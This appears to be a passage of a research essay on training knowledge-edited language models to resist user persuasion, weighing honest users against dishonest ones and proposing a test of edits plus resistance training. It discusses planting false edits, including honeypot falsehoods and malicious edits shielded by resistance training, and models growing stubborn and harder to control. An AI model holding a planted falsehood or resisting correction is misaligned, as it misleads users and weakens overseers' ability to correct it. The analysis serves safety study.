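The case for training a model to hold its answer is strongest when the edit replaces an outdated fact. A user who remembers the old answer may be sincere, confident and wrong, and whatever remains of that answer in the weights will push the model toward agreeing. The model usually can't check what the user says, and a dishonest user can easily invent a source. Safety researchers who implant a falsehood for a honeypot also need the model to maintain it under questioning.

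Training a model to resist persuasion also protects careless and malicious edits. A user with the source in front of them may be the only person in the conversation who can notice a bad edit, and a model that holds its answer will repeat the mistake to everyone else. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to persuasion could make models more stubborn and harder to control. Someone who plants a false edit could also add resistance training to protect it.

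People who favour openness can argue that good evidence should change a model's answer, and that a mistaken concession does limited damage because the next user will get the edited answer again. This holds if the edited fact is about a novelist, but not if the edit hides dangerous instructions, because a misuser needs to succeed only once. Openness is also of little value if the model can't judge which claims to accept. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B gave way to almost every claim, right or wrong, about its knowledge answers.

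It would be better for the model to hold its answer against a bare contradiction and reconsider when it can inspect a document that the user didn't write. The training sets described here don't teach this distinction, because their persuaders supply only model-written text, with nothing to look up. Developers can still correct a model that holds its answer by editing it again, but only if they learn of the mistake, so it would help if the model acknowledged the dispute and suggested a way to check the answer.

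None of these four studies combines persuasion training with weight edits. Three trained unedited models, and Ma and colleagues edited a model without training it to handle disagreement. A direct test would make the same true and false edits to an untrained model, a resist-only version and a mixed version, then run the same persuader against each. If plausibility decides the outcome, the mixed version should keep edits with a large initial lead, true or false.

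The order of editing and preference training would also need testing, because preference training after an edit might weaken the edit, and many successive edits after the training might change how the model responds to evidence.
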